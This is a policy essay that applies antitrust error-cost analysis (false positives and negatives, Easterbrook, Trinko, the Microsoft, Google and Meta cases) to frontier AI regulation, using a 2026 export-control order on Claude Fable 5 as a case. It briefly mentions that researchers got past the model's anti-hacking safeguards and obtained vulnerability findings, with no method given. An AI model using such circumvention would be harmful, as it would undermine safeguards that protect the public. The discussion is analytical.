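# False positives and false negatives in regulating frontier AI: do the US and EU antitrust approaches carry over?

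## What counts as a mistaken intervention, and what counts as a missed one?

Frontier AI regulation covers the laws and government actions aimed at companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments seldom know for certain whether a company or model is safe, so they may restrain a company that posed no danger or leave alone one that did. Competition lawyers have argued over the same two mistakes for decades. Competition law, called antitrust in the US, restrains powerful firms that shut out their rivals, but such firms can look much like firms that are simply competing hard. US law is usually said to put more weight on not restraining innocent firms, and EU law on not missing guilty ones. Whether either approach suits frontier AI depends first on what counts as a mistake.

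Suppose a company plans to release a new model in a week, and a regulator must decide by then whether to stop it. The company's own tests found no serious hazard. A former engineer says managers cut the last round of testing short. An outside laboratory got past the model's safeguards twice but obtained nothing it could not have got from older models. This evidence does not settle whether the release is dangerous, and requiring another month of tests would not avoid the choice, because that would also delay the release. The regulator can block or allow the release, and the release may be dangerous or safe, so there are four possible outcomes.

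| | The release is in fact dangerous | The release is in fact safe |
|---|---|---|
| **The regulator intervenes** | Correct intervention: the public avoids the harm and pays for it with a delay | False positive (type I error): the public waits for a useful model, and other developers grow wary |
| **The regulator does not intervene** | False negative (type II error): the harm occurs, and other developers see that thin testing goes unpunished | Correct restraint: the model reaches its users on time |

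A false positive is an intervention against conduct or a developer that was harmless or beneficial. A false negative is a failure to intervene against conduct or a developer that was harmful. The terms come from statistics and medical testing, so "positive" means a finding of danger. Both labels depend on the truth about the developer, not on how well the regulator reasoned. An official who follows every procedure but stops a harmless model has still made a false positive. The table simplifies by treating danger as a yes or no. A risky release can turn out well by luck, so a year without harm is only weak evidence that the regulator was right to leave it alone.

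Error cost is the loss to society from a mistaken decision, including its effect on others who adjust to the rule. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025), an economist's treatment of both errors in AI regulation, assigns a cost to each of the four cells. The cost of an error is then the cost in the wrong cell minus the cost in the right cell of the same column. If the release is dangerous, even the correct decision carries the cost of delay, so the cost of a false negative is the harm minus what it would have cost to prevent it. Decision cost is the separate cost of gathering evidence, deciding and complying, whether or not the decision is right. *Error Costs in Digital Markets* (Manne, 2020) describes the aim of this approach in antitrust as minimizing the expected sum of the costs of false positives, false negatives and running the system.

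### The order against Fable 5

A real case arose in the United States in June 2026. On 9 June the AI company Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of partners in cyber defence, had fewer. Three days later the government used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from both. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called it the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

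The evidence was mixed, much as in the invented case. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had identified software vulnerabilities for them. Anthropic answered that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that a coalition of leading security experts made the same argument. A senior official disagreed and blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic trained a new filter, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

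The order looks like a false positive if weaker models could do the same things, since withdrawing this one would then have prevented very little. The public record suggests they could, but its technical account comes largely from Anthropic, which had a strong reason to want the order lifted. The order also led to Fable 5 returning with a different filter, so nobody can observe how the original release would have gone. An order to repair the filter could have been right even if withdrawing the model from everyone for nineteen days was wrong.

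The episode also shows the difference between error costs and decision costs. If Fable 5 was safe, the error costs include the work that customers could not do with it and any effect on other developers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) emphasized the effect on developers, arguing that applying the same standard to every company would almost entirely stop the release of new models. The decision costs arose whether or not the government was right. For example, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace which of their internal tools called the two models and which of their staff were foreign nationals, and companies had to pay for that search.

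### Why one error trades against the other

Suppose the regulator reduces its evidence on each developer to a single danger score and intervenes against every developer above a cutoff. Dangerous developers score higher on average, but some safe developers with poor paperwork score above some dangerous ones that hide their problems well. Because the two groups overlap, lowering the cutoff catches more dangerous developers but also more safe ones, and raising it catches fewer of both.

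Kaivanto models this with signal detection theory, a statistical method for telling a signal from noise. The quality of the evidence enters as one number,

d′ = (θ₁ − θ₀) / σ

where θ₁ is the average score of the dangerous group, θ₀ the average score of the safe group, and σ the scatter within each. With bell-shaped scatter and d′ = 1, a cutoff halfway between the averages misses 31% of dangerous developers and restrains 31% of safe ones. A regulator that cannot live with so many misses might lower the cutoff until it misses only 10%. It then restrains 61% of the safe developers. With better evidence the same 10% comes cheaper: at d′ = 2 the regulator restrains 24% of safe developers, and at d′ = 3 about 4%. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and estimate nothing about actual companies.

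The same trade-off applies to individual requests in Fable 5. Anthropic uses small AI systems called classifiers to block requests that look like hacking attempts. It deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, accepting more annoyed users so that fewer dangerous requests would get through. The classifier it added after the June order stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often than before.

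A regulator can reduce both kinds of error in two ways. If it has been reading its evidence carelessly, it can read it better, since the trade-off between the errors applies only to a regulator that already uses its evidence well. Otherwise it needs better evidence, which raises decision costs. Anthropic says that it and its outside testers, including the US government, spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A dispute over how effective the safeguards were still broke out within days.

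Hovenkamp (2022), in *Antitrust Error Costs*, points out that a decision made on imperfect information has to weigh how much harm an error would do as well as how probable it is. Ten needless two-week delays may do less harm than one disaster but more than a minor leak, so regulators can't just count errors. They have to compare the harm from each kind of error to determine how probable danger must be before intervening can be expected to do less harm than waiting.

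### Who is regulated, and by what measures

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level. The term was in regulatory use by the time *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discussed managing such models' risks to public safety. Officials partly decide where the frontier lies. Under the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyberattack and defence capabilities.

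People also disagree about what the regulator should judge. Some would regulate AI models, and others only particular uses of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating large developers themselves. The choice determines how far a mistake spreads, because a wrong decision about a company can affect everything it makes, while a wrong decision about one use of a model doesn't affect the other uses.

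An intervention here means any compulsory measure by a public authority. The mildest is a demand for information. Stronger measures require a developer to publish its safety plans, report accidents, submit a model to outside testers or repair a particular safeguard. More severe measures delay a release, limit who may use the model (as the June order did), recall a model already in use or, at the extreme, halt training. The June order did not rest on a general power to halt training, but the idea has support inside the industry. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested two ways to slow development: limit the computing power used for AI research, or legally bar the training and release of new models until matching safeguards exist. He prefers the bar because it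 gives companies a reason to build the safeguards.

Voluntary steps fall outside the definition. The company itself chose the six-week delay that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026, and the June executive order only invites developers to show the government their models, for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. In practice, voluntary and compulsory steps can be hard to tell apart. Later in June the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners first. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) described this as the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Although this was a request, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff about it while the order against Anthropic was still in force, and a company in that position might well doubt that it was free to refuse.

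Each measure has its own error costs, as Kaivanto stresses, so it makes little sense to ask in general whether a regulator should intervene. A needless demand for documents takes up some of a safe developer's staff time, while a needless halt to training could lose the developer its place in the market. But demanding documents does little to prevent a dangerous release if the developer hands them over and launches anyway.

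### The two antitrust systems

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits firms from monopolizing a market or trying to. A firm may lawfully have a monopoly, but it may not win or keep one by shutting out rivals instead of serving customers better. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits a dominant firm from abusing its position, for instance by charging unfair prices or forcing buyers of one product to take another.

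The two systems also give the decision to different bodies. In the United States, the federal courts mainly decide. The government can sue, and so can customers or rivals who have suffered a loss. Private plaintiffs bring many of the cases, partly because a winner collects three times the loss (treble damages). In the EU, the European Commission, an administrative body, investigates the firm, decides whether it broke the law and sets the fine. The EU courts review the decision if the firm challenges it. National authorities and courts also apply Article 102.

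In antitrust, a false positive means holding a firm liable for conduct that helped competition, and a false negative means failing to hold a firm liable for conduct that harmed competition. In *The Easterbrook Theorem*, Wright and Mungan (2021) cite a US appeals court's point in its 2001 Microsoft judgment that exclusion and vigorous competition both take countless forms and are hard to tell apart. A steep price cut, the standard example, benefits customers now but may also drive out a rival that would have kept prices low later.

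*Rhetoric and Reality* (Wagner-von Papp, 2014) sets out the usual contrast between US and EU antitrust law. On this view, US federal law takes seriously the danger that false positives will stifle competition, while observers see EU law as interventionist and disproportionately concerned with false negatives. The two therefore differ in their error-cost balance, which is the weight a legal regime gives to avoiding one kind of error when that means making more of the other. US law accepts more false negatives to reduce false positives, and EU law does the reverse. People often state this backwards, perhaps because "the EU accepts false positives" sounds like "the EU is concerned about false positives".

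Weighing error costs leads to the American position only if one also assumes that false positives do more harm than false negatives. The jurist Frank Easterbrook argued for this premise in 1984, and the Supreme Court took it up in its *Trinko* decision of 2004. Manne, who shares the concern about false positives, lists the premise separately and concedes that it is contested. Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of Error Cost Analysis*, thinks that American conservatives have got the facts about both errors wrong, yet calls decision theory itself a neutral tool. A government could therefore apply the antitrust method to AI and arrive at either the American or the European balance between the two errors, depending on how much harm it believes each one does.

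### Do AI laws copy antitrust, and should they?

These are separate questions. Whether AI laws do copy the antitrust attitudes is a factual question, and the early signs conflict. The June executive order resembles American antitrust. In it, the White House refuses to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation" and says the order's section on frontier models does not authorize compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the same administration forced a model off the market on disputed evidence. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called this the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI. Kaivanto notes that the European Commission wrote an "innovation principle" into its AI policy, a commitment to consider how new rules would affect innovation. On a modest reading, this requires the Commission to consider the harm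 false positives would do.

Whether AI laws should copy American antitrust's leniency or European antitrust's strictness depends on the reasons for doing so. Even a perfect match between American AI law and American antitrust would show only that lawyers follow habits. Easterbrook trusted markets to limit the damage from a false negative, because high monopoly profits attract competitors who reduce them. Someone who wants the same leniency for AI developers has to identify what would limit the damage from a dangerous model. The case for European strictness requires showing that needless restraints on AI do little enough harm to be tolerable.

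## Why does US antitrust law fear false positives?

US courts did not always fear false positives. In 1967 the Supreme Court ruled against Sealy, a joint venture of about 30 mattress makers that had divided the country into sales territories. Most of the members also sold other brands in competition with Sealy, and hundreds of other firms made mattresses, so the territories could hardly have raised prices. The Court condemned the territories anyway, because at the time it banned such agreements between competitors whatever their effect.

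In *The Limits of Antitrust*, Easterbrook (1984) used Sealy as one of many examples of false positives. He blamed judges' suspicion of unfamiliar practices. When a firm could not explain such a practice, judges tended to ban it, on the theory that banning something with no known benefit does no harm. Easterbrook thought the theory was wrong because firms often discover what works long before anyone can say why. Every successful practice also hurts some rivals, and antitrust law encourages them to sue.

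### Easterbrook's premises

Easterbrook's argument starts from the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful. He believed that most cooperation between firms is beneficial. His example was tying, where a seller makes customers who want one product take another as well. Suppose 5% of tying arrangements are harmful and courts get 10% of cases wrong. Out of 100 arrangements, courts would condemn 4.5 of the 5 harmful ones and 9.5 of the 95 harmless ones. About two-thirds of the condemned arrangements would be harmless.

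Whether courts should leave tying alone depends on how harmful each kind of error is, as well as on that count. Leaving it alone would avoid 9.5 false positives but add 4.5 false negatives. This would reduce total harm unless a false negative is more than about twice as harmful as a false positive. Easterbrook also made up these numbers to illustrate his point. As a sign that courts err often, he noted that appeals courts had reversed 17.3% of civil antitrust cases in 1983. That figure covers only appealed cases and doesn't separate firms wrongly condemned from firms wrongly excused.

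Easterbrook's other premises suggest that a false negative does less harm than a false positive. One is that markets erode monopoly, so the harm from wrongly excusing a monopolist shrinks with time. He admitted that this could take a long time, and he thought the purpose of antitrust was to speed it up. *Easterbrook on Errors* (McChesney, 2010) applies the same reasoning to cartels, which are groups of competitors that agree to fix prices. Each member can gain by undercutting the others, so a cartel that a court wrongly acquits tends to fall apart.

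Easterbrook was more cautious about cartels and wanted to keep the flat ban on them. He cited evidence from a government study that enforcement had reduced electrical equipment prices by 4–10%. A reduction that large suggests the cartels were not about to collapse on their own.

Easterbrook thinks judicial mistakes last longer because courts follow precedent. When the Supreme Court condemns a practice, every firm that uses it risks a lawsuit. A firm that is sued will usually deny using the practice rather than defend its benefits, so judges seldom get a chance to reconsider. Some of Easterbrook's own examples fit this premise poorly. The Supreme Court had recently dropped a flat ban on certain sales territories after ten years and overruled another doctrine after thirty-seven. Those are long times to forbid a useful practice, but a monopoly can last as long.

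Easterbrook also thought that wrongly banning a practice usually does more harm than wrongly allowing one. Suppose a firm makes 100 units for $10 each and sells them at that price. It then adopts a practice that saves 50 cents a unit but also lets it raise the price to $11, and sales fall to 90. The firm saves $45 on the units it still makes. The lost sales cost society only about $5, because the customers who stopped buying valued the product at between $10 and $11. Banning the practice would therefore leave society about $40 poorer.

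But the remaining customers pay $90 more than before. The practice produces a net gain only if that $90 counts as a transfer from customers to the firm rather than a loss. Easterbrook counted it as a transfer because he thought antitrust should pursue only economic efficiency. He conceded in a footnote that firms may spend heavily to win and keep monopoly profits, which could make the true loss much larger.

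### Keeping the cost of deciding down

Manne's aim of minimizing the combined cost of errors and decisions comes from Easterbrook, who also counted as a cost the beneficial practices that firms abandon out of caution. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Abbott on the Apple e-books case* explains that finer rules may reduce errors but raise decision costs, because businesses must spend more to work out what the law allows. Under the open-ended test that US courts applied to most practices, almost any fact about an industry could matter, so each side had reason to keep searching for more.

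Easterbrook proposed five filters to end weak cases early. A court would first ask whether the firm had market power, meaning the ability to raise prices significantly without losing so many sales that the increase was unprofitable. It would then ask whether the practice could enrich the firm by harming consumers. If so, it would look at whether other firms in the industry did business differently, whether output had fallen, and who was suing. Easterbrook thought a lawsuit by a competitor was often a sign that the practice was good for customers. Only a case that passed all five filters would go to a full inquiry.

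The same method can produce a strict rule. Easterbrook supported the ban on price-fixing cartels because almost all of them do harm, so judging each one separately would cost more than it saved and let too many escape punishment. He was lenient towards other practices because of his beliefs about how often they do harm and how long the harm lasts.

### *Trinko* and the regulators who were already there

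The U.S. Supreme Court adopted the concern about false positives in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), known as *Trinko*. The case arose from a 1996 law that required the old local telephone monopolies, including Verizon in New York, to open their networks to new competitors. A competitor that signed up a customer had to send the order through Verizon's computer systems, and in late 1999 competitors complained that many orders were going unfilled.

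The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and New York's Public Service Commission investigated. Verizon paid $3 million to the US Treasury, became liable to its competitors for another $10 million, and had to report regularly on its performance. The day after Verizon settled with the FCC, a New York law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T sued Verizon on behalf of itself and similar customers. The firm sought treble damages under Section 2, claiming that Verizon had neglected its competitors' orders so as to discourage people from switching to them.

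The law firm lost, and no justice dissented. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for six of the nine, started from the rule that even a monopolist generally has no duty to help its competitors. The Court had upheld an exception in 1985, against a ski company that ended a joint ticket with a smaller neighbour and then refused to sell tickets to that neighbour even at full retail price. Turning down that money suggested that the company expected to gain more by weakening its rival. Verizon had never chosen to share its network, so its delays did not suggest the same motive.

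Scalia then weighed error costs in considering whether to create a new exception. Verizon might fail to fill a rival's order for reasons unrelated to shutting out competitors. The disputes would be highly technical and extremely numerous, and judges would get some of them wrong. Drawing on an earlier case, he warned that "false condemnations" do particular damage because they discourage the kind of competition that antitrust exists to protect. He feared that firms would invest less in networks if courts might force them to share the results. His argument differed from Easterbrook's in that it did not rely on the market to wear down the monopolist's power soon.

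Lawyers who quote this passage often leave out the benefits that Scalia weighed against the disadvantages. He expected an antitrust case to add only slight benefits because the two regulators were already policing Verizon and had acted within months of the complaints. He called the regulatory regime "an effective steward of the antitrust function". Where nothing in the regulation performs that function, he wrote, the benefits of antitrust are worth "its sometimes considerable disadvantages".

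With that condition restored, *Trinko* is a narrower precedent. Under it, courts should be slow to add a new antitrust duty where another authority already polices the conduct, but it gives no reason to leave an industry alone when nobody polices it. Scalia also argued that, even if false positives were no problem, judges are badly placed to supervise the daily details of how one company serves another.

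*Trinko* has nonetheless had broad influence. In *The Roberts Court and the Limits of Antitrust* (2011), Thomas Lambert interpreted the Supreme Court's later antitrust decisions as a continuing effort to keep both error costs and decision costs low.

### *Microsoft* and the rivals that might have been

Three years before *Trinko*, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with a different kind of uncertainty in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001). The case concerned Windows, which had a monopoly among operating systems for personal computers. Programmers wrote mainly for Windows because most people used it, and people used it because it had the most programs. Netscape's Navigator browser and the Java programming technology threatened this cycle because programmers could write software to run on them instead, and that software might then work on any operating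 system. Microsoft used restrictive contracts and other tactics to keep both from reaching users.

Nobody knew whether Netscape's Navigator browser and Sun's Java would have succeeded. The trial judge found too little evidence that they would already have brought real competition to Windows if Microsoft had left them alone. Microsoft argued that the government had therefore failed to prove its case, because it had not shown that Microsoft's conduct had preserved its monopoly.

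The appeals court disagreed. It said that in a government suit to stop the conduct, a court may infer the link if the conduct reasonably appears capable of contributing significantly to the monopoly. The judges concluded that shutting out young, unproven competitors is the kind of conduct that can help preserve a monopoly, and that Navigator and Java looked like such competitors when Microsoft acted. Microsoft's lawyer had conceded in court that a company like Netscape could grow from nothing into a "potentially lethal competitor" within about a year.

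The judges called this test of causation "rather edentulous", or toothless, but accepted it for the sake of deterrence. If the government had to reconstruct what the market would have looked like without the monopolist's conduct, a monopolist could protect itself by crushing rivals early, before they could prove their worth. The judges reasoned that Microsoft should bear the consequences because its own conduct had made the question unanswerable. But they had already found that conduct anticompetitive and were unsure only how much harm it had done. Easterbrook was writing about cases where a court can't tell whether the conduct was harmful at all.

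The same judges were quite concerned about false positives in other parts of the case. They threw out the finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolize browsers, because the government had neither defined a browser market nor shown that new firms would struggle to enter it. The trial judge had also ruled that bundling Microsoft's browser with Windows was illegal under a near-automatic ban on tying. The appeals court sent that claim back for a fuller inquiry, because it had no close precedent for combining software in this way and thought that applying the old rule mechanically carried a serious risk of harm.

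The appeals court also vacated the order to split Microsoft into two companies. The trial judge had refused to hold a hearing on the remedy, although Microsoft had named 23 witnesses who would dispute the government's facts, and he had explained his decision in four paragraphs. He had based the order on three violations, and only one survived the appeal. The appeals court reassigned the case to another judge because he had given secret interviews to reporters during the case.

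Beyond these failings, the court said that a break-up needs a clearer sign that the illegal conduct created or preserved the monopoly. An inference strong enough to stop the conduct might not be strong enough to dismantle the company, and one that had grown as a single organization would be hard to divide. The remedy that eventually survived left Microsoft whole but required it to disclose technical information that other firms' software needed to work with Windows. (The European Commission brought its own case against Microsoft, over different conduct.)

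### The critics and the replies

Most critics accept the method of weighing error costs but dispute Easterbrook's estimates. The first objection, Markovits's *The Limits to Simplifying Antitrust* (1984), appeared in the same volume of the *Texas Law Review* as Easterbrook's article. Hovenkamp, who co-writes the leading US antitrust treatise, thinks Easterbrook used a sound general idea to justify a bias against enforcement. Baker thinks Easterbrook's followers exaggerate how often false positives occur and how much they matter, and play down false negatives. In particular, Baker doubts that new competitors reliably discipline a monopolist.

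Easterbrook counted on new competitors to correct false negatives, but many Section 2 cases concern conduct that keeps new competitors out. Microsoft, for example, blocked Navigator and Java, which could have weakened the Windows monopoly. If a court wrongly excuses conduct like that, the monopoly may last as long as the conduct keeps working.

Easterbrook's examples also mostly involve firms without market power. Sealy had hundreds of competitors, and a television maker in another of his cases had about 5% of the US market. Firms that small can't raise prices for long whatever they do, so condemning their practices achieves nothing and may prohibit something useful. Section 2 is aimed at firms that have monopoly power or are close to getting it. Suits against those firms would pass his market-power filter and reach his later questions, where the argument for leniency is much weaker.

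The premise about precedent also applies to false negatives. When a court wrongly excuses a tactic, other dominant firms learn that they can use it, and later courts follow the decision. New competitors may eventually undo the damage in one market, but the ruling still protects the tactic in others.

Alan Devlin and Michael Jacobs argue in *Antitrust Error* (2010) that errors persist because economists often cannot tell whether a borderline practice helps or harms competition. If they are right, courts will keep producing both false positives and false negatives even after hearing the best experts.

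Manne and Joshua Wright defend Easterbrook by pointing to innovation. *Innovation and the Limits of Antitrust* describes a recurring pattern in which a firm tries a new product or business practice, economists suspect monopoly, and courts react with hostility. Economists later work out how the practice helps customers, but the law only sometimes changes in response. Courts are therefore most likely to misjudge new practices, and those mistakes do the most harm in an economy that depends on innovation. Wright and Mungan extend the argument to how much proof courts should demand.

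This is a better argument than the general claim that markets correct themselves, because it explains why courts would err in one direction. But fast change also makes some false negatives worse. The *Microsoft* judges thought it especially dangerous to let monopolists crush unproven rivals in industries "marked by rapid technological advance". Courts find it hard to tell whether a new practice is harmful, but a monopolist can also easily destroy a new competitor before anyone knows what it was worth. Neither point shows which error courts have made more often.

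### Google, and what generative AI changed

A court recently had to deal with both kinds of uncertainty in the Google search case. In 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had violated Section 2 by paying phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers to make its search engine the default, on terms that shut out rivals. These payments came to more than $26 billion in 2021. Mehta ruled on the remedy on 2 September 2025, in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025).

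Google argued that Mehta could do no more than ban the exclusive terms unless the government proved that Google would have lost its dominance without them. Mehta rejected this, relying on *Microsoft*. Nobody could work out how search would have developed over more than ten years under different contracts, and Google's own economist did not claim to know. He also cited the treatise that Hovenkamp co-writes, which says that at the remedy stage "any plausible doubts should be resolved against the monopolist".

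He therefore went further than a ban. Google must give qualified competitors some of the data it has gathered from the web and its users. It must also supply them with search results and advertisements, largely on ordinary commercial terms, while they build their own technology. The judgment lasts six years.

However, Mehta refused the two most drastic measures. One was forcing Google to sell Chrome, its web browser, whose default setting accounts for about a fifth of US searches. He found that Google had stayed dominant partly through good engineering and shrewd decisions, so the government had not met the stricter *Microsoft* standard for breaking up a company. Chrome also depends heavily on Google's other systems, and a sale would probably have made the browser worse. Even the government's economist expected the sale to move only about 7% of the market to rivals.

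The government also asked Mehta to ban nearly all of Google's payments to the companies that distribute its search engine. He thought the reasons were sound, since the money gave those companies a strong incentive never to switch. But the companies had also come to depend on it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, feared that losing the payments could put it out of business, and Samsung warned that it might have to raise phone prices. Mehta said he could not predict these harms with any certainty, but that the risk was large enough to justify rejecting the ban.

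Google could not escape liability, or the order to share data, by pointing out that nobody knew how search would have developed without its contracts. But uncertainty about the side effects of a payment ban was enough for the court to reject the ban. This difference makes sense if the false positive to fear is an excessive remedy, because a mistaken ban would have harmed browser developers, phone makers and phone buyers, who had not broken the law.

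Generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text and other material on request, gave reasons both to tighten and to loosen the remedy. No witness at the earlier trial over whether Google had broken the law described it as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. Mehta therefore extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's Gemini app and Google Assistant, so that Google could not shut rivals out of distribution for AI products as it had for search.

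Yet AI also made Mehta more willing to let the payments continue. Investors who had once avoided internet search were now putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI companies, some of whose products might replace it. This gave him "hope" that Google would not just outbid everyone if better products appeared, and he did not want to handicap Google in a field that was already highly competitive.

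The evidence only partly supported that hope. Mehta found that AI companies were competing hard and that many had entered the market. OpenAI estimated that it had about 85% of US use of such products in December 2024, against 7% for Google's Gemini. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But Google's searches had risen by 1.5–2% since it added AI summaries to its results. Microsoft had improved its Bing search engine with AI, but Mehta knew of no resulting gain in market share.

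Brookings' *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* cites a June 2025 study in which website visits from AI tools were growing 165 times faster than visits from ordinary search but still made up less than 1% of traffic. Mehta had found that Google's market share rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020, with no serious challenger. He was therefore relying on competition that had been absent for more than a decade and had only begun to appear when he ruled.

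He limited the harm from a possible mistake by saying he was prepared to reconsider a payment ban if the other remedies did not substantially restore competition. If the forecast about AI proves too optimistic, the court can correct the false negative later, though it can't restore the competition lost in the meantime.

The decision costs were large in any case. The government filed the case in October 2020. The September opinion ran to more than 200 pages, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia followed it with a 95-page opinion in December 2025 to settle the details of the judgment. Google appealed the following month, and the government then filed its own appeal.

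### Meta, and a market that moved on

The government lost its case against Meta, the owner of Facebook, two months after the Google remedy ruling. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sued in December 2020. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the FTC claimed that Meta had illegally maintained a monopoly in "personal social networking", partly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC had reviewed and allowed both purchases at the time, as Wilson Sonsini's *Federal Court Doesn't "Like" FTC Claim That Meta Is a Monopolist* notes.

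On 18 November 2025, after a six-week trial, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to prove that Meta has a monopoly now, not just that it had one when the FTC sued or when Meta bought Instagram and WhatsApp. He concluded that the FTC had failed to do so. In passages quoted in Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly*, he reasoned that short videos recommended by AI had largely replaced friends' posts in social media feeds, so Meta's apps now compete with TikTok and YouTube. Once he counted those two, Meta's share was too small for a monopoly.

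Boasberg accepted that the FTC's market might have existed in 2012, 2014 or even 2020, and he did not find that the purchases had been harmless. If Meta had a monopoly for some of that time, the FTC's decision to allow the purchases may have been a false negative that competition later corrected, much as Easterbrook would have predicted. But the correction would have taken years, and it would not have helped users and advertisers in the meantime. A test based only on present market conditions also favours the defendant in slow cases, because the market has more time to change before the judge rules.

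Wilson Sonsini called the Meta ruling the government's first defeat on the merits in its monopolization cases against the large technology platforms. By then, two federal judges had found that Google illegally monopolized markets, one in search and one in advertising, and the cases against Amazon and Apple were still pending, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals*. The FTC appealed the Meta ruling in January 2026.

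## Why does EU competition law accept more false positives?

### The European case against Microsoft

In September 1998, while the US government was suing Microsoft over browsers, Sun Microsystems asked Microsoft for technical information about Windows. Sun made software for work group servers, which store files, run printers and manage user accounts in an office. Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers, so a server that could not communicate fully with Windows was hard to sell. Microsoft, which also sold server software, pointed Sun to material it had already published. Sun complained to the European Commission that December.

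The Commission took more than five years to decide. In March 2004 it found that Microsoft had abused its dominant position by withholding this "interoperability information" and by selling Windows only with Windows Media Player built in. It fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to disclose the information to makers of competing server software and to offer a version of Windows without the player. The Court of First Instance (2007), then the lower of the EU's two main courts, upheld almost all of the decision.

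EU law normally lets even a dominant firm choose whom it deals with. Refusing to license intellectual property is an abuse only if competitors in a neighbouring market cannot do without that property, and the refusal both excludes effective competition there and keeps a new product that customers want off the market. Even then, the refusal is lawful if the firm shows an objective justification. These conditions guard against false positives, and Microsoft argued that the Commission had weakened them.

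Microsoft wanted the Commission to prove a "high probability" that competition would disappear, where the Commission had referred to a risk. The court dismissed this as a quarrel over terminology, in a judgment reproduced by the journalist Fortt (2007) in *Full text*. It held that the Commission did not have to wait until rivals were gone or nearly gone. The court saw even more reason to act early because the market had network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it, and competition in such a market is hard to restore once lost. The court also loosened the new-product condition, accepting that a refusal that holds back technical development can be enough.

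Microsoft's share of cheaper servers had grown from 25% in 1996 to 65% in 2002. A better product could also explain that growth, but the timing counted against Microsoft. Sun had built a server product that worked with Windows, using code that Microsoft had licensed to AT&T. In 2001 Microsoft and AT&T did not extend the licence to newer technology, and Sun's product stopped working with the current version of Windows. Customers also rated competing servers higher on reliability and security, which they considered important.

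Microsoft's main defence was that forced disclosure would destroy its incentive to invent, which is the harm a false positive is supposed to cause. The court required Microsoft to prove this harm. It found the company's arguments "vague, general and theoretical" and noted that other firms in the industry routinely disclosed such information. In *Trinko*, by contrast, the US Supreme Court had treated lost investment as a likely result of forced sharing without asking Verizon to prove it.

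The media player claim depended on how software reached users. Until the spring of 1999, the rival RealPlayer had almost twice as many users as Windows Media Player. From that May, Microsoft supplied computer makers only with copies of Windows that included its own player. The Commission would normally have presumed that tying products in this way was harmful, but people could download other players, often for free, so it examined the actual effects.

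Of the 207 million personal computers shipped worldwide between October 2001 and March 2003, 196 million came with Windows and therefore Windows Media Player. Companies that put music and video online said that preparing it in extra formats raised their costs by about 50% on average, which gave them a reason to favour the format nearly everyone could play. Among people with several players, the share who used Microsoft's most rose from 22% in 1999 to 45% in August 2003, while the share who used RealPlayer most fell from 50% to 19%.

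Microsoft answered that its rivals were still in business and that the average person used more media players than before. The court replied that the Commission had found a "reasonable likelihood" that the tie would weaken competition too much for an effective market to survive, and that this was enough, since the Commission had never predicted the end of all competition. In the US case, the appeals court had sent the browser-bundling claim back for a fuller inquiry into harms and benefits. The European court thought Microsoft's unmatched advantage in distribution would have been enough by itself to decide the matter.

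The remedies were fairly mild. Microsoft could keep selling Windows with the player. It had to disclose specifications, which describe what a program must do, but not its source code. The court struck down one part of the decision, which made Microsoft pay for an independent trustee with access to its staff, premises and code, because the Commission had no power to create such a role.

Microsoft sold the version of Windows without the player at the same price as the full version, and hardly anyone bought it. The remedy therefore did customers little harm if the Commission was wrong about the tie, and little good if it was right. The disclosure order mattered more and was harder to supervise. In 2008 the Commission fined Microsoft a further €899 million, later cut to €860 million, for charging rivals too much for the information.

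### The dispute with Washington

Thomas Barnett, who ran the US Justice Department's antitrust division, criticized the judgment on the day it appeared. In *Assistant Attorney General for Antitrust, Thomas O. Barnett, Issues Statement* (2007), he feared that the court's standard would harm consumers "by chilling innovation and discouraging competition". He said that US law protects "competition, not competitors", and encourages even dominant firms to compete hard unless someone can show harm to consumers.

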